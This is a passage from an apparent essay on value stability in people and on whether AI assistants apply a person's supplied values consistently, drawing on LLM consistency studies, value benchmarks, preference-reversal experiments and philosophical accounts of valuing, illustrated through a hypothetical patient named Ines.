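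Keswani and colleagues also trained a model on a single session and tested it on the later ones. For the group that was unstable on both measures, errors increased with the number of choices since training. This trend was statistically significant in three of four tests and narrowly missed significance in the fourth. Random error would make predictions equally bad throughout, so this again suggests that some people's way of deciding changed within two weeks.

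### Unstable judgements and unstable values

A person's judgement about an act can change while the values behind it stay the same. In the earlier example of paired choices, Ines gave independence twice the weight of safety. When one arrangement was better for independence and worse for safety by the same amount, she picked it about 63 percent of the time. If the assistant asked her about that choice on Monday and again on Friday, she would give different answers about 46 percent of the time, even though her weights had not changed.

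A person's values can also change without changing her choices. Suppose another arrangement leads by 0.5 on both values, so that Ines picks it about 94 percent of the time. If her weights swapped, so that safety counted twice as much as independence, she would still pick it 94 percent of the time. The clear kidney pair is similar, because patient A is better on everything except work hours. People could have changed their weights considerably during the two weeks and still favoured A, so 99 percent stability on that pair is poor evidence that their values stayed the same.

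A change in a person's weights can show up only in fairly close choices, which are also the ones where she makes the most errors. If Ines's weights swapped, she would pick the first arrangement 37 percent of the time instead of 63, so one reversed answer would be almost no evidence of a change. The assistant would need more than 25 answers from before the change and as many from after it for the difference to be twice its standard error, though it could spread these over many different close choices.

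Neither kidney study measured its participants' general values, and the long panels did not ask people to decide cases, so the quick reversals in the kidney studies are compatible with the slow change in the panels. Someone who gives the kidney to the patient with more dependents on Monday and to the one who has waited longer on Thursday may value fairness and benevolence as much on both days. She may have made a mistake on a close call, or she may have come to think that fairness requires respecting the queue, which changes the value's grounding but not its importance.

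Suppose Ines said last month that she would rather recover in her flat, but now says she prefers the clinic. The assistant could repeat the question a few days later, mixed in with others, and ask for her reasons. If she switches back to preferring the flat, the two options were probably close for her. If she still prefers the clinic because she has learned that the nurses there let patients set their own hours, her judgement has changed but she values independence as much as before. If she says she no longer minds depending on people, the assistant has its first direct evidence that the value itself has changed.

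## Whether AI systems apply a given set of values consistently

Even if Ines's assistant has an accurate and recent description of her values, it could reach one verdict when she describes her options and another when her son describes them. A system applies a value consistently if it gives the same verdict when only irrelevant features of a case change, and a different verdict when a relevant feature changes enough to matter.

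### A test with two halves

A small test set for Ines's independence could include the question of whether her son or a shop should provide her evening meals. Ines would decide the right answers in advance, while she is well.

| Version of the case | Kind of change | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Her son cooks for her every evening, or a shop delivers meals that she pays for | Original | Shop |
| The same options in reverse order | Irrelevant | Shop |
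| The same question in Spanish | Irrelevant | Shop |
| The same question, but she lives on a different street | Irrelevant | Shop |
| Her son spends one week teaching her to cook sitting down, and then she manages alone | Relevant | Son |
| Her son has to order and pay for every delivery, or he fits a lower worktop so that she can cook | Relevant | Son |

A system that always answers "the shop" gets four of the six right, and would get a perfect score if the test contained only irrelevant changes, even though it ignores her independence. Testers should therefore report scores for relevant and irrelevant changes separately. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) found that eight models identified mostly the same moral features of a case after irrelevant changes, but warns that such tests are better at detecting failures than at certifying success.

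Some studies of consistency measure a model's own tendencies by asking for its verdicts, while others measure fidelity by giving it a person's values and checking whether it follows them. Ines's assistant needs to follow her values, but the model's own tendencies also matter because they may decide any case her description leaves open.

### Rewording, question format and language

Recent models seem to give the same moral verdict when only the wording of a dilemma changes. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, ten moral dilemmas in two wordings each. Every model gave the same yes-or-no verdict on at least nine of the ten pairs, with or without reasoning first. But ten pairs are too few to reliably distinguish a model that is consistent 95 percent of the time from one that is consistent 80 percent.

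A much larger study used slightly older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, took 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Four models judged who was at fault, before and after various changes:

| What changed | How often the verdict changed |
|---|---|
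| Nothing: the same question again | 4–13%, depending on the model |
| A trivial detail or a single sentence | 7.5% |
| The narration, such as from first to third person | 24.3% |

The first row is the baseline for the second. Trivial edits changed the verdict about as often as simple repetition did, so the edits themselves probably had little effect. Changing the narrator clearly did have an effect. Verdicts were least stable in ambiguous cases, much as people's verdicts were least stable for closely matched kidney patients.

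The format of the question mattered most. On a smaller sample with equal numbers of each verdict, two structured formats that differed only in the order or placement of the instructions produced the same verdict 67.6 percent of the time. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva added a format that presented only the dilemma and let the model reply freely, all three formats produced the same verdict in only 35.7 percent of cases. Part of that drop may come from the scoring, because another model sorted the free replies into five verdicts, and two people doing the same job agreed on only 66 percent of them.

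Consistency between languages varies greatly from model to model. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) asked eight models how they would vote on yes-or-no questions in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9 percent of votes, and Mistral on 50 percent. Grok and Qwen both scored 83.3 percent, but much of Grok's consistency could come from nearly always answering no. Grok answered yes on only 6 to 17 percent of votes in each language. A system that answered at random with those rates would give the same answer in all four languages about 61 percent of the time, compared with about 12 percent at Qwen's rates, which were close to half.

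The overall result can also change even when answers to single questions agree closely. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared the official wording of a 62-item political questionnaire with a paraphrase. Models' answers to the two English versions correlated at 0.92. Yet four of the five models gave reliably more left-wing economic answers in Spanish than in English when given the paraphrase, compared with only one when given the official wording.

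### When a relevant feature changes

In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) tested whether models' own moral judgments change with context. They took 302 dilemmas in which someone could break a moral rule, for instance by killing a gang leader to save hostages. They then changed one thing at a time, either spelling out the benefit of breaking the rule, describing the victims' suffering vividly, or making the victims members of the decision-maker's family. Nearly all 22 models became more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points.

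A survey of 132 people found shifts similar in size to the models'. People's answers shifted most when the victims were family (12 points) and least when the benefits were explicit (8 points), whereas most models shifted most in response to the benefits. A model that agreed with people on the original dilemmas did not necessarily shift as they did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with people on half of those dilemmas, but its shifts when the victims were family barely correlated with theirs (0.09). The survey covered only 20 dilemmas, so these correlations are rough.

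A shift in the assistant's answer can also be a failure. For example, the answer might shift when vivid details about suffering are added, even though they don't change the outcome of the act. Someone who wants her assistant to be impartial could call that shift an error, while someone else could call it proper sensitivity. Someone has to decide which features are relevant before a tester can mark the answers, and when the values are Ines's, that decision is hers to make.

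### Stated values and the advice that follows

A model may say that a value matters and then give advice that doesn't reflect it. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) measured this gap, which also concerns a model's own tendencies. For each request for advice, a model said whether the answer should encourage each of Schwartz's ten basic values, discourage it or stay neutral. The model then wrote the advice, and another model judged which values it encouraged or discouraged.

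GPT-4o scored 0.45 and Gemini 3 Flash 0.48 on a scale where the maximum is 1 and random labels would get about 0.30. Making the models reason before giving advice lowered the score for three of the four and raised it slightly for Gemini. GPT-4o often mentioned values such as achievement and power in its reasoning but left them out of its reply.

The scores probably exaggerate the problem, because the scoring treats a value that the advice never mentions as neutral. A model that endorses six values and then writes a short reply promoting three of them loses marks for the other three, even though it advised against none of them. For Ines, a reply about rehabilitation is harmful if it works against her independence, but not if it only leaves out tradition. A test for her assistant should count omissions and contradictions separately.

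Research on this gap began with simpler multiple-choice tests. Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, found that GPT-3.5-turbo's actions matched its stated values at rates mostly below 0.25. The highest rate for any model was 0.653, for GPT-4o mini. Rakshit and colleagues scored their models differently, so the two sets of figures don't show whether the gap has narrowed.

### Following values that somebody supplies

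Models follow the values they are given most easily when those values are extreme. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) told models to act as a person governed by a single principle. That principle became the most strongly expressed value in all 20 combinations of model and value, even for power and hedonism, which the models did not favour by default. Telling a model to care less about a value may work less well. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) found that in several models, including GPT-4.1 and Qwen3, prompts to express a value more had a clear effect, while prompts to express it less had only a moderate one.

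Ines has no supreme principle, and her assistant has to keep several values in proportion. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (Atif, Saha and Choudhury, 2026) studied a situation closer to hers. It used answers to the World Values Survey to create 1,238 personas, each placed high, medium or low on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from survival to self-expression. Three models played these personas in 3,895 conversations about subjects such as the retirement age, and another model judged which values they expressed.

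| Model | Expressed the assigned values at the start | Changed values later | Expressed the assigned values at the start, without demographic details |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 1.9% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.6% | 3.9% | 68.3% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 32.1% | 6.4% | 39.0% |

More than half of the personas failed to express their assigned values even in their first two conversations. The low rates of later change are therefore less reassuring, because a persona that starts with the wrong values and keeps them counts as stable. Moderate personas did especially badly. The share of personas in the middle of both scales fell from 19.8 percent at assignment to between 6.6 and 13 percent by the end, depending on the model.

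The last column suggests that models follow their assigned values less closely when a persona also includes age, religion and similar details. But some of the improvement from removing those details may come from an easier mix of personas. The version without them used only 82 personas, spread evenly over all the combinations of values, so it contained a smaller share of the moderate profiles that models handle worst.

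A person who talks to the assistant can also pull it away from the values it was given. While Ines is ill, her son might do most of the talking, and he might care mainly about her safety. In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) simulated such conflicts in ten-turn conversations. They steered three open models towards one of two opposed values, such as self-direction and security, by giving instructions or changing the models' internal activity. Another model played a user who pushed for the same value or its opposite.

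Without steering, all three models leaned towards self-direction over security and universalism over power. When the value supplied in the assistant's instructions conflicted with the user's, the side that matched the model's unsteered leaning prevailed in 39 of 48 comparisons. It made no systematic difference whether that side was the instructions or the user.

An assistant built on one of these models might therefore protect Ines's independence from her son's arguments only because the model already favours independence. A neighbour who puts security first could write an equally clear profile and get much worse service. A test of fidelity has to include people on both sides of a value conflict, as Liscio and colleagues recommend, because otherwise a model's bias can be mistaken for adherence to the person's profile.

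The supplied values also lost influence as conversations went on. When Qwen3-14B was instructed to favour self-direction and the user pushed for security, its lean towards self-direction fell from 2.10 on the study's scale to between 0.1 and 0.4 by the second turn. Changing the models' internal activity reduced this loss, but in some directions it made them repeat themselves until the text was useless. These measurements come from a probe, a small program that reads values from a model's internal activity. It is only moderately accurate, and nobody has checked its readings of these conversations against human judgement.

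That early fall may help explain why two studies reached different results on drift. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Li and colleagues, who found that models drifted significantly from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation. Atif and colleagues found little drift, but their baseline was a persona's first two conversations, which averaged about ten turns each. If the assigned values faded after one or two turns, Atif and colleagues would have counted the persona as never having expressed them.

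### The Deep Value Benchmark

In all of these fidelity studies, the researchers tell the model what the values are. An assistant that learns from a person's choices first has to infer the value behind them. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain her treatment options. They all happen to practise family medicine. An assistant could conclude that she values having a say in her treatment or that she likes family doctors, but only the first conclusion would help her choose a surgeon.

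The benchmark recreates this coincidence on purpose and then removes it:

1. **Training choices tie a value to a superficial feature.** The model reads 5, 20 or 40 choices by an imaginary user. The user might always prefer an AI tool that avoids harm and writes formally to one that promotes justice and writes informally.
2. **Test choices separate them.** The model predicts whether the same user would pick a tool that avoids harm but writes informally, or one that promotes justice and writes formally.
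3. **The score is the share of predictions that follow the value.** A model that always follows the value scores 1, one that always follows the superficial feature scores 0, and guessing gives 0.5.

The values were six moral duties described by the philosopher W. D. Ross, such as keeping promises and repairing past wrongs, and five of Schwartz's basic values. The researchers combined them with eight areas of life, such as healthcare and finance, and with 20 superficial features, which they had screened by asking people how shallow each one was. In a separate check, people matched the options to the intended values and features 98 percent of the time.

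The nine models scored 0.30 on average, meaning they followed the superficial feature in about 70 percent of cases. All nine scored below 0.5.

| Larger model | Score | Smaller model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.40 | Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.34 |
| GPT-4o | 0.25 | GPT-4o mini | 0.27 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.24 | GPT-4.1 mini | 0.23 |
| | | GPT-4.1 nano | 0.35 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.24 | Llama 3 8B | 0.37 |

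Larger models did slightly worse overall, though not in every family. Giving them more examples made almost no difference. Telling the models explicitly to follow the deeper value raised the average only to 0.33, and asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 0.25, apparently because their reasoning often focused on the superficial features. Scores also varied by value, from well below the average for keeping promises to 0.51 for tradition. All nine models date from 2024 or early 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

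A score of 0.30 shows a systematic lean towards superficial features, since random errors would give 0.5. It is less clear that each of these predictions is a mistake, because the training choices fit both explanations perfectly, just as Ines's train tickets fit both a love of trains and a love of independence. A cautious assistant would ask the user which explanation is right, but the benchmark accepts only "Option A" or "Option B". Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that following the value is not always the reasonable prediction, and suggest that differences between models may be more informative than the raw scores.

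In a side experiment, the researchers told models which values the options stood for, and the models matched them accurately. The main difficulty therefore seems to be inferring a value from choices rather than recognising a named one. This is a reason to give Ines's assistant a value profile she has checked, rather than let it generalise from her bookings. However, *Model vs. User* shows that the effect of instructions can fade, so a named value can still lose its influence.

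### One act or a whole week

Every test so far has scored one verdict at a time. Tzeng and Dignum question whether a single verdict is the right unit. In their example, a man who normally cycles takes the car to work in severe weather, and says he will make up for it by not driving to a museum at the weekend. They argue that a person doesn't have to act on a value every time, as long as he stays aligned with it over a long period.

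Suppose his office is 5 kilometres away and the museum is 30. In a normal week he cycles to work and drives to the museum and back, a total of 60 kilometres by car. In the week of the storm he drives to work and back once, a total of 10 kilometres, and leaves the car at home on Saturday. A test that scores each act separately would record a failure on the day of the storm, although he drove 50 kilometres less than usual that week.

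Tzeng and Dignum describe a parent who takes the children to school by bicycle, arrives late for a meeting and then feels less motivated to support an environmental policy at work. The policy could have done far more good than the bicycle ride, so driving may have been the greener choice that morning.

A test can allow for this by giving the model a record of earlier choices and scoring the whole period. The tester can then vary the record like any other relevant feature. The model would face the same choice about Saturday twice, once after a week of cycling and once after the drive in the storm. If the man wants to compensate, his assistant should be more reluctant to suggest the car after the drive. Verplanken and Holland found that people acted on a value after going against it, which suggests that some people do compensate. Sauter and Schirmer ran every dilemma in a separate session,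 as many such studies do, so the model had no earlier choice to compensate for.

Scoring a whole period would miss harm that later acts can't repair. Tzeng and Dignum also describe an employee who values transparency but whose manager tells her to withhold information from a client during negotiations. She can be open afterwards, but the client may already have signed. So the test still needs a minimum standard for single acts whose damage would be permanent.

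It would also fail to catch broken promises for a while. On the day of the storm, a man who will compensate looks the same as one who only says he will, and any failure can count as temporary if the period is long enough. Tzeng and Dignum concede that it becomes unclear when a temporary deviation has become permanent. A designer could require the assistant to record each deviation when it happens, with a reason and a deadline for making up for it, and count the deviation as a failure if the assistant misses the deadline.

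A model can score well on average even as its adherence to a value fades. Qwen3-14B's average over ten turns still favoured self-direction, the value in its instructions, although most of the effect had disappeared after the first turn. A model that was compensating would lapse and then return to the value. To distinguish the two patterns, a tester has to look at the order of the acts as well as their total.

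## Whether there is a settled fact about what a person values

Testing whether an assistant follows Ines's values requires knowing the right answers, and so far Ines has supplied them. This assumes she has answers before she is asked. She may rank independence above safety whether or not anyone asks, just as she has a shoe size whether or not anyone measures her foot. A record of that ranking would then be right or wrong. But she may instead form the ranking only when someone asks for it. In that case, a different question could produce a different ranking, and the assistant might learn very little from her travel choices about what she wants in her rehabilitation.

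### A disposition behind the choices

The philosopher David Lewis (1999), in *Dispositional theories of value*, defines a value as anything of the appropriate kind that we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. Nolan (2021), in *What Would Lewis Do?*, explains Lewis's terms. To value something is to desire to desire it. Conditions are ideal when a person has imaginative acquaintance with the thing, which means vividly imagining what it would be like. "We" can mean a whole community or, at its narrowest, only the speaker.

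Applied to Ines, the definition separates three things:

1. On a bad morning, she wants her son to do everything for her.
2. She wishes she wanted to manage by herself, so managing by herself is something she values.
3. Managing by herself is a value for her if she would still have that wish after fully imagining life with and without it.

A disposition can exist even when nothing reveals it, as a sugar cube in a dry cupboard is still soluble. On this account, Ines's values can be settled even though her choices are imperfect evidence of them. Her train bookings show what she wanted on forty mornings, but not what she wished she wanted, or whether she would still wish it if she saw the alternatives clearly. A value profile could also be accurate about what she values now and wrong about what she would value under ideal conditions, especially if she has never been inside a rehabilitation clinic.

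The assistant could look for the disposition by helping her become better acquainted with the options. She could spend a day at the clinic and a day in the adapted flat, and hear about each from people who like it and people who don't. Reaching the same view whichever she tried first would be evidence that she had the disposition all along, while a view that depended on the order would count against a single disposition. Lewis's defenders could reply that she was not yet fully acquainted with the options, but unless they said beforehand how much acquaintance is enough, no result could count against his theory.

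Murphy (1999) notes that philosophers who define a person's good by what she would desire in a hypothetical situation generally require her to be very well informed in that situation. David Sobel and Connie Rosati doubt that such a person could judge what is good for the actual one. Being content with one way of life may depend on not knowing what the others are like, so nobody could be fully acquainted with all of them at once. Someone who had learned that much might also have changed so much that her wishes were no longer a guide to the original person's. The objection is weaker for Ines, who has to imagine recovering in three places rather than living every possible life.

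### Valuing as judgment and commitment

In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) distinguishes wanting from valuing. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet, but he places no value on the injury, not even a small value that other considerations outweigh. Watson identifies a person's values with the principles and ends that she would describe, "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment", as part of a good, fulfilling and defensible life. If the squash player sometimes gave in to his urge, a reward function fitted to his conduct might give injury a positive weight. On Watson's account, that weight would misrepresent his values, even though it correctly described his motives.

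Upbringing can also separate the two. In another of Watson's examples, a man raised never to divorce still feels averse to it, although he sees no justification for staying married. This suggests a fourth explanation of Ines's train tickets. Her mother may have taught her never to be a nuisance, and she may think the rule silly whenever she considers it calmly. Her bookings would then express a feeling instilled by her upbringing rather than something she values.

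Values in this sense should last longer than wants, because they are mostly long-term aims and principles that a person is willing to defend. Watson adds that a desire can temporarily influence someone's judgment. After a sleepless night, Ines might say that independence is overrated. If she said the opposite the day before and says it again the day after, the assistant has reason to discount what she said that morning.

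The philosopher Sigrún Svavarsdóttir (2020) treats valuing something for its own sake as an attitude that gives rise to feelings as well as motives that are stable across time and circumstances, and to habits of attention and deliberation. If Ines values independence in this way, she should be pleased when she manages the stairs, resent it when someone dresses her without being asked, and notice the handrails in other people's bathrooms. An assistant could look for these signs, and finding several together would be better evidence than another forty train tickets.

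However, this account makes stability part of the definition. If Ines's concern for independence faded within a month, we would conclude that she had never valued it in this sense. The definition therefore can't show that people's values are stable. We would need evidence to find out how many of the things people call their values meet it.

Watson says that if a person is never inclined to act on an alleged value, even in the right circumstances, that counts against her holding it. He also concedes that coherent life plans are something of a fiction for most people, and that a person's standpoint may not be completely determinate. She may have conflicts she cannot resolve and face questions she doesn't know how to answer.

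Critics have questioned the authority of these calm judgments. *Verdictive Organization of Desire* cites Harry Frankfurt's observation that people care more about their own children without believing them more valuable than other children. An assistant that recorded only judgments of worth would miss this. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* objects that Watson gives no reason to think people evaluate themselves correctly, so his account only moves the problem from desires to values. Watson makes a similar complaint about Frankfurt's own theory, which relies on desires about desires. He argues that these are still just desires, and that it isn't clear why they should represent the person. The complaint also seems to apply to Lewis, although he at least requires a wish to survive vivid acquaintance with the alternatives.

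These disputes matter to an assistant only when the evidence conflicts. If Ines's judgments, feelings and conduct all favour independence, every account so far supports the same entry in her profile. If she calls independence overrated but is miserable whenever she loses it, the assistant has to decide which kind of evidence to trust.

### Two bets that change places

The opposing view is that people often construct a preference while they answer a question. The best-known evidence comes from Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*. They built pairs of bets with about the same average payoff. One bet in each pair was likely to win a modest amount, and the other had a smaller chance of a large prize:

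| | Safer bet | Riskier bet |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | 99% | 33% |
| Amount won | $4 | $16 |
| Amount lost otherwise | $1 | $2 |
| Average payoff | $3.95 | $3.94 |

In the first experiment, 173 students chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning a ticket to play each, and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. If a student has one ranking of the two bets in a pair, she should put the higher price on the bet she chose.

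Of 173 students, 127 (73 percent) put a higher price on the riskier bet in every pair where they had chosen the safer one. The reverse, choosing the riskier bet but pricing the safer one higher, was rare.

Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people answer the two questions in different ways. Someone naming a price starts from the amount to win and adjusts it downwards for the odds and the possible loss, but not by enough. If she starts from $16 and cuts it in half, she prices the riskier bet at $8, about twice its average payoff. For the safer bet, she starts from $4 and hardly needs to adjust. When she chooses between the bets, she has no such starting point, because she can compare them feature by feature.

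A second experiment with 49 pairs supports this explanation. When the riskier bet had the larger possible loss, people chose the safer bet more often, but the difference in losses did not affect their prices. The size of the riskier bet's prize relative to the safer one's affected prices but not choices. An analyst who estimated how much these people cared about losses would therefore get one answer from their choices and another from their prices.

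### Could the reversals be mistakes?

Lichtenstein and Slovic tested whether random error, which also makes people answer a repeated question inconsistently, could explain the reversals. Their simple model assumes that each person has one true order for a pair of bets, but reports the wrong order at one rate when choosing and at another when pricing. If p is the probability that a person truly prefers the safer bet, the value of p × (1 − p) can be calculated from the results. It can't exceed 0.25, its value when p is one half, but the three experiments gave 0.295, 0.315 and 0.270, so the model didn't fit.

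Even when p is one half, the model predicts that both kinds of reversal are equally common. In the first experiment, 42.5 percent of all responses were reversals of the expected kind and only 3.1 percent were of the other kind. The test rules out errors that are equally likely in either direction, though more elaborate models of error may do better. Collins and James (2015), in *Response mode and stochastic choice together explain preference reversals*, found fewer reversals when people valued a bet by stating a probability instead of an amount of money. They think both the way people answer and noise in their choices contribute to reversals.

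Low stakes don't explain the reversals either. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972) repeated the experiment in a Las Vegas casino, where gamblers staked their own money. With bets that were profitable on average, players chose the safer bet 229 times and put a higher price on the riskier one in 185 of those cases (81 percent). The predicted reversals also appeared in 76 percent of the relevant cases with bets that lost money on average. A habit of overpricing would have worked against those reversals, so the effect doesn't seem to come from players asking high prices just to keep playing. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to explain the effect away by controlling for weak incentives and misunderstanding, but the reversals persisted.

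### What the reversals leave settled

The reversals can be interpreted in two ways. People may already have a ranking of these bets, which one or both questions distort. Lichtenstein and Slovic seem to have had this in mind in 1972, when they wrote that people's strategies may "do an injustice" to an "underlying system of values". Or people may have no ranking of these bets until they have to form one to answer a question. Lichtenstein and Slovic later edited a book called *The Construction of Preference*.

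If the second reading is right for Ines, no profile can accurately state her ranking of the flat and the clinic before someone asks her. Suppose she picks the flat when the assistant offers her both, but says she would pay more per month for the clinic, perhaps because a question about money makes her think of the nurses and equipment it buys. An assistant that learned from her choices would rank the flat first, and one that learned from the amounts she named would rank the clinic first. Neither would be mistaken, because her ranking would depend partly on which question someone chose to ask.

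Evidence that the reversals fade as people learn more about the options would favour the first reading. In a later experiment, economists let people watch the bets play out before they decided. Those who then chose the safer bet also put a higher price on it, on average. Lewis's account predicts something like this, because people become better acquainted with the bets by watching them. But someone who thinks values are constructed can say that the experience gave people a ranking they had lacked. Researchers could test these explanations by varying what people experience, for instance by having some watch the bets and others calculate the average payoffs. If both methods produced the same ranking in each kind of person, it would be harder to argue that the methods created it.

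Another reply is that people construct fine trade-offs, but their coarser values are settled. The bets in these experiments were all close in average payoff, and nobody seems to have been unsure whether winning money is better than losing it. Similarly, Ines may definitely care about both independence and safety without having an exact exchange rate between them. Lewis's theory fits this reply well. According to Nolan, Lewis thought that values are diverse and incommensurable, and he declined to explain how to balance them. Even if Lewis is right that facts about value exist, they may not include any importance weights.

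The assistant can still act on coarse values when one option wins across the whole range, as with the driver whose weights were only roughly known. Suppose Ines's choices imply that independence has 1.5 times the weight of safety, and the payments she names imply 3 times. If the flat leads the clinic by 0.4 on independence and trails by 0.3 on safety, it wins at any ratio above 0.75, so it wins under both ratios. If it leads by 0.2 and trails by 0.4, it wins only at ratios above 2, so it wins under the ratio from her payments but loses under the ratio from her choices. The range is tentative, because a third way of asking might produce a ratio of 0.5.

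The assistant can't find the unsettled cases by asking Ines how sure she is. The students rated the strength of their preferences from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong), and the average was 2.94. When they chose the safer bet, their average rating was about the same whether they later reversed themselves (3.10) or not (3.06).

To be useful, coarse values also have to distinguish Ines from other people. It could be settled that she cares more about living alone than most people do, even if every number is unstable. If questions about money push everyone's ratio up, Ines may still be above average whichever question researchers ask. Researchers could test this by asking many people both kinds of question. If the people who care most about independence in one format were no more likely than anyone else to rank high in the other, even the coarse reply would be doubtful.

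### Reflection that partly makes its result

Some philosophers take the middle position that reflection both discovers a person's values and helps to form them. The best-known procedure for such reflection is what John Rawls called reflective equilibrium. A person compares her general principles with her judgments about particular cases, and revises whichever she trusts less until they fit.

Ines might start with the principle that she doesn't want to depend on anyone. But she happily pays a shop to deliver her groceries, and she let a neighbour dig her garden in return for jam. So she revises the principle to cover only help that she can't pay for or return. Then she remembers that her sister looked after her for a month, which she was never able to repay. She can make an exception for her sister, or decide that she was wrong to feel comfortable about that month.

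The procedure does not guarantee that she reaches the same conclusion whichever she does. A constructivist, who thinks that suitable reflection makes a value hers, can accept either conclusion, because on this view there was no earlier fact about her sister's help for it to match. Most constructivists would still limit what she could conclude, because reflection starts from feelings and judgments she already has. For example, she could not sincerely reason her way to the view that she enjoys being helpless.

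On this view, values can be signals, but mainly after the person has reflected. Ines's conclusion about help guides her next choice because she now accepts it, while her earlier bookings are only what she reflected on. If the view is right, her choices will fit her stated values better after reflection than before, and people who start from similar judgments can reach different conclusions and keep to them. If people who started from different cases, with different interviewers, kept reaching the same conclusions about themselves, the better explanation would be that they had found something already there. If their conclusions made no difference to later choices, reflection would seem to have neither found nor made a value.

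Consistency alone isn't enough to tell which conclusion is right. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's third experiment, 14 students played for real money. The experimenter then interviewed the 11 who had reversed themselves and pressed them to become consistent. He explained that he could exploit their answers. If a student priced the riskier bet at $6 and the safer one at $3.90 but preferred the safer one, he could sell her the riskier bet for $6, let her swap it for the safer one, and buy that back for $3.90. She would have lost $2.10 without playing either bet.

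Six students changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three more did so after hearing about this scheme. The other two insisted that their original answers reflected their true feelings. A student could become consistent by changing either the choice or the price, but the two changes would produce opposite rankings. Lichtenstein and Slovic do not report which answer the students changed or whether the changes lasted.

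### Whether a proposed summary measures or shapes

An assistant that drafts a summary of Ines's values and asks for her approval raises the same problem, even if it applies no pressure. Klingefjord and colleagues had GPT-4 draft value cards for participants, and people reported leaving with a clearer idea of what mattered to them. They might have recognised something they had always valued, or adopted a well-phrased suggestion. Either would feel like clarity, so we can't tell from their approval which happened.

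The risk was greater in a later step of that study. GPT-4 wrote stories in which a fictional person moved from one value to another, and participants said whether the person had become wiser. The researchers designed the stories to make the change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and they acknowledge that the method is susceptible to the model's biases. A useful check would be to show other participants an equally persuasive story about the opposite change. If most people approved of both changes, the votes would reflect how the stories were written.

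Similar checks would work for a summary of one person's values:

| Check | Result if the summary measures | Result if it shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the summary with choices the person makes before reading it | It predicts them better than a stranger's summary does | It predicts them no better |
| Offer an equally well-written rival that fits the same record | She rejects the rival, whichever comes first | She approves whichever she reads first |
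| Ask again weeks later, in another way and through another person | Her choices are much as they were before she read it | Her choices have moved towards the summary |

Many summaries will do some of both. Suppose a summary correctly predicts 70 percent of a group's choices between two options before the group reads it and 85 percent afterwards. Reading the summary can't have caused the first figure, which is 20 points better than guessing. A comparison group that makes the same choices twice without reading anything might rise from 70 to 75 percent, because thinking about such choices makes people more consistent. The summary would then account for the other 10 points of the 15-point rise.

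Even those 10 points might not mean that the summary shaped what people wanted, since reminding people what they value could help them make fewer slips. The researchers could test this by giving a third group the rival summary. If that group's choices moved 10 points towards the rival, the wording of each summary would be influencing what people wanted. If the rival had no effect, the original summary more likely helped people act on something they already valued.

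Ines can't be in all three groups, but her assistant could run the first check by storing its summary, asking her about several new cases, and only then showing her the summary. It could also offer her two explanations of her train journeys at the same time, one about managing by herself and one about sparing her son the trouble. And it could mark which sentences in her profile are her own and which it proposed, so that it doesn't later treat her approval of its wording as independent evidence that the wording was right.

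## Deciding which changes in a person's values to follow

Suppose Ines recovers, goes home and lives there for two more years. The oldest entries in her assistant's profile are now five years old, and they describe someone who always takes the train to her sister's house. On her last eight trips, however, she has let her son drive her. The assistant has to decide whether this change should alter the profile, and at least four explanations fit:

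- The change is noise. The weather was bad for a few weeks, and she will soon go back to the train.
- She has grown. Being looked after taught her that accepting help doesn't have to be humiliating.
- She is under pressure, because her son sulks when she turns him down.
- The assistant caused it. Since her accident it has listed the lift first, and she tends to pick the first option.

### Present, past and future selves

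The simplest rule is to follow whatever Ines values now. In standard decision theory, a person chooses by her present beliefs and values, and letting her past values override them looks like paternalism. *Choosing for Changing Selves*, by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2018), includes a case that suits this rule well. Blandine wanted for years to be a musician, but she has lost all interest and now wants to study particle physics. On the same day, friends invite her to join a band and a university offers her a place. Few people would tell her to join the band because she used to want to be a musician.

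The rule does worse when the effects of a choice come much later. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Erik, can pay £50 now for a trip to a theme park when he is ninety. He would love the trip today, so his present values favour paying, but he probably won't enjoy it at ninety.

Following future values instead is also risky, because a choice can give a person the values that lead them to approve of it. For example, Deborah wants a baby but has a virus that would very probably cause a child conceived now to develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. A child conceived in three months would be in no such danger. If she doesn't wait, she will love the child she has and be glad she didn't wait, but that future gladness seems a bad reason not to wait.

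Pettigrew's solution is to treat a person as a group of past, present and future selves. The present self makes the decision on behalf of the whole group, using a weighted average of how much each self values each outcome. His main example is Aneri, who can join the police or become a conservation officer. Police work leaves little room for self-direction, so it doesn't suit her now, but police officers tend to become more conformist, and she would probably come to like it. The first two columns of numbers are his, and the other two apply two possible weightings:

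| | Value to present self | Value to future self in that job | Average with equal weights | Average with 80% on present self |
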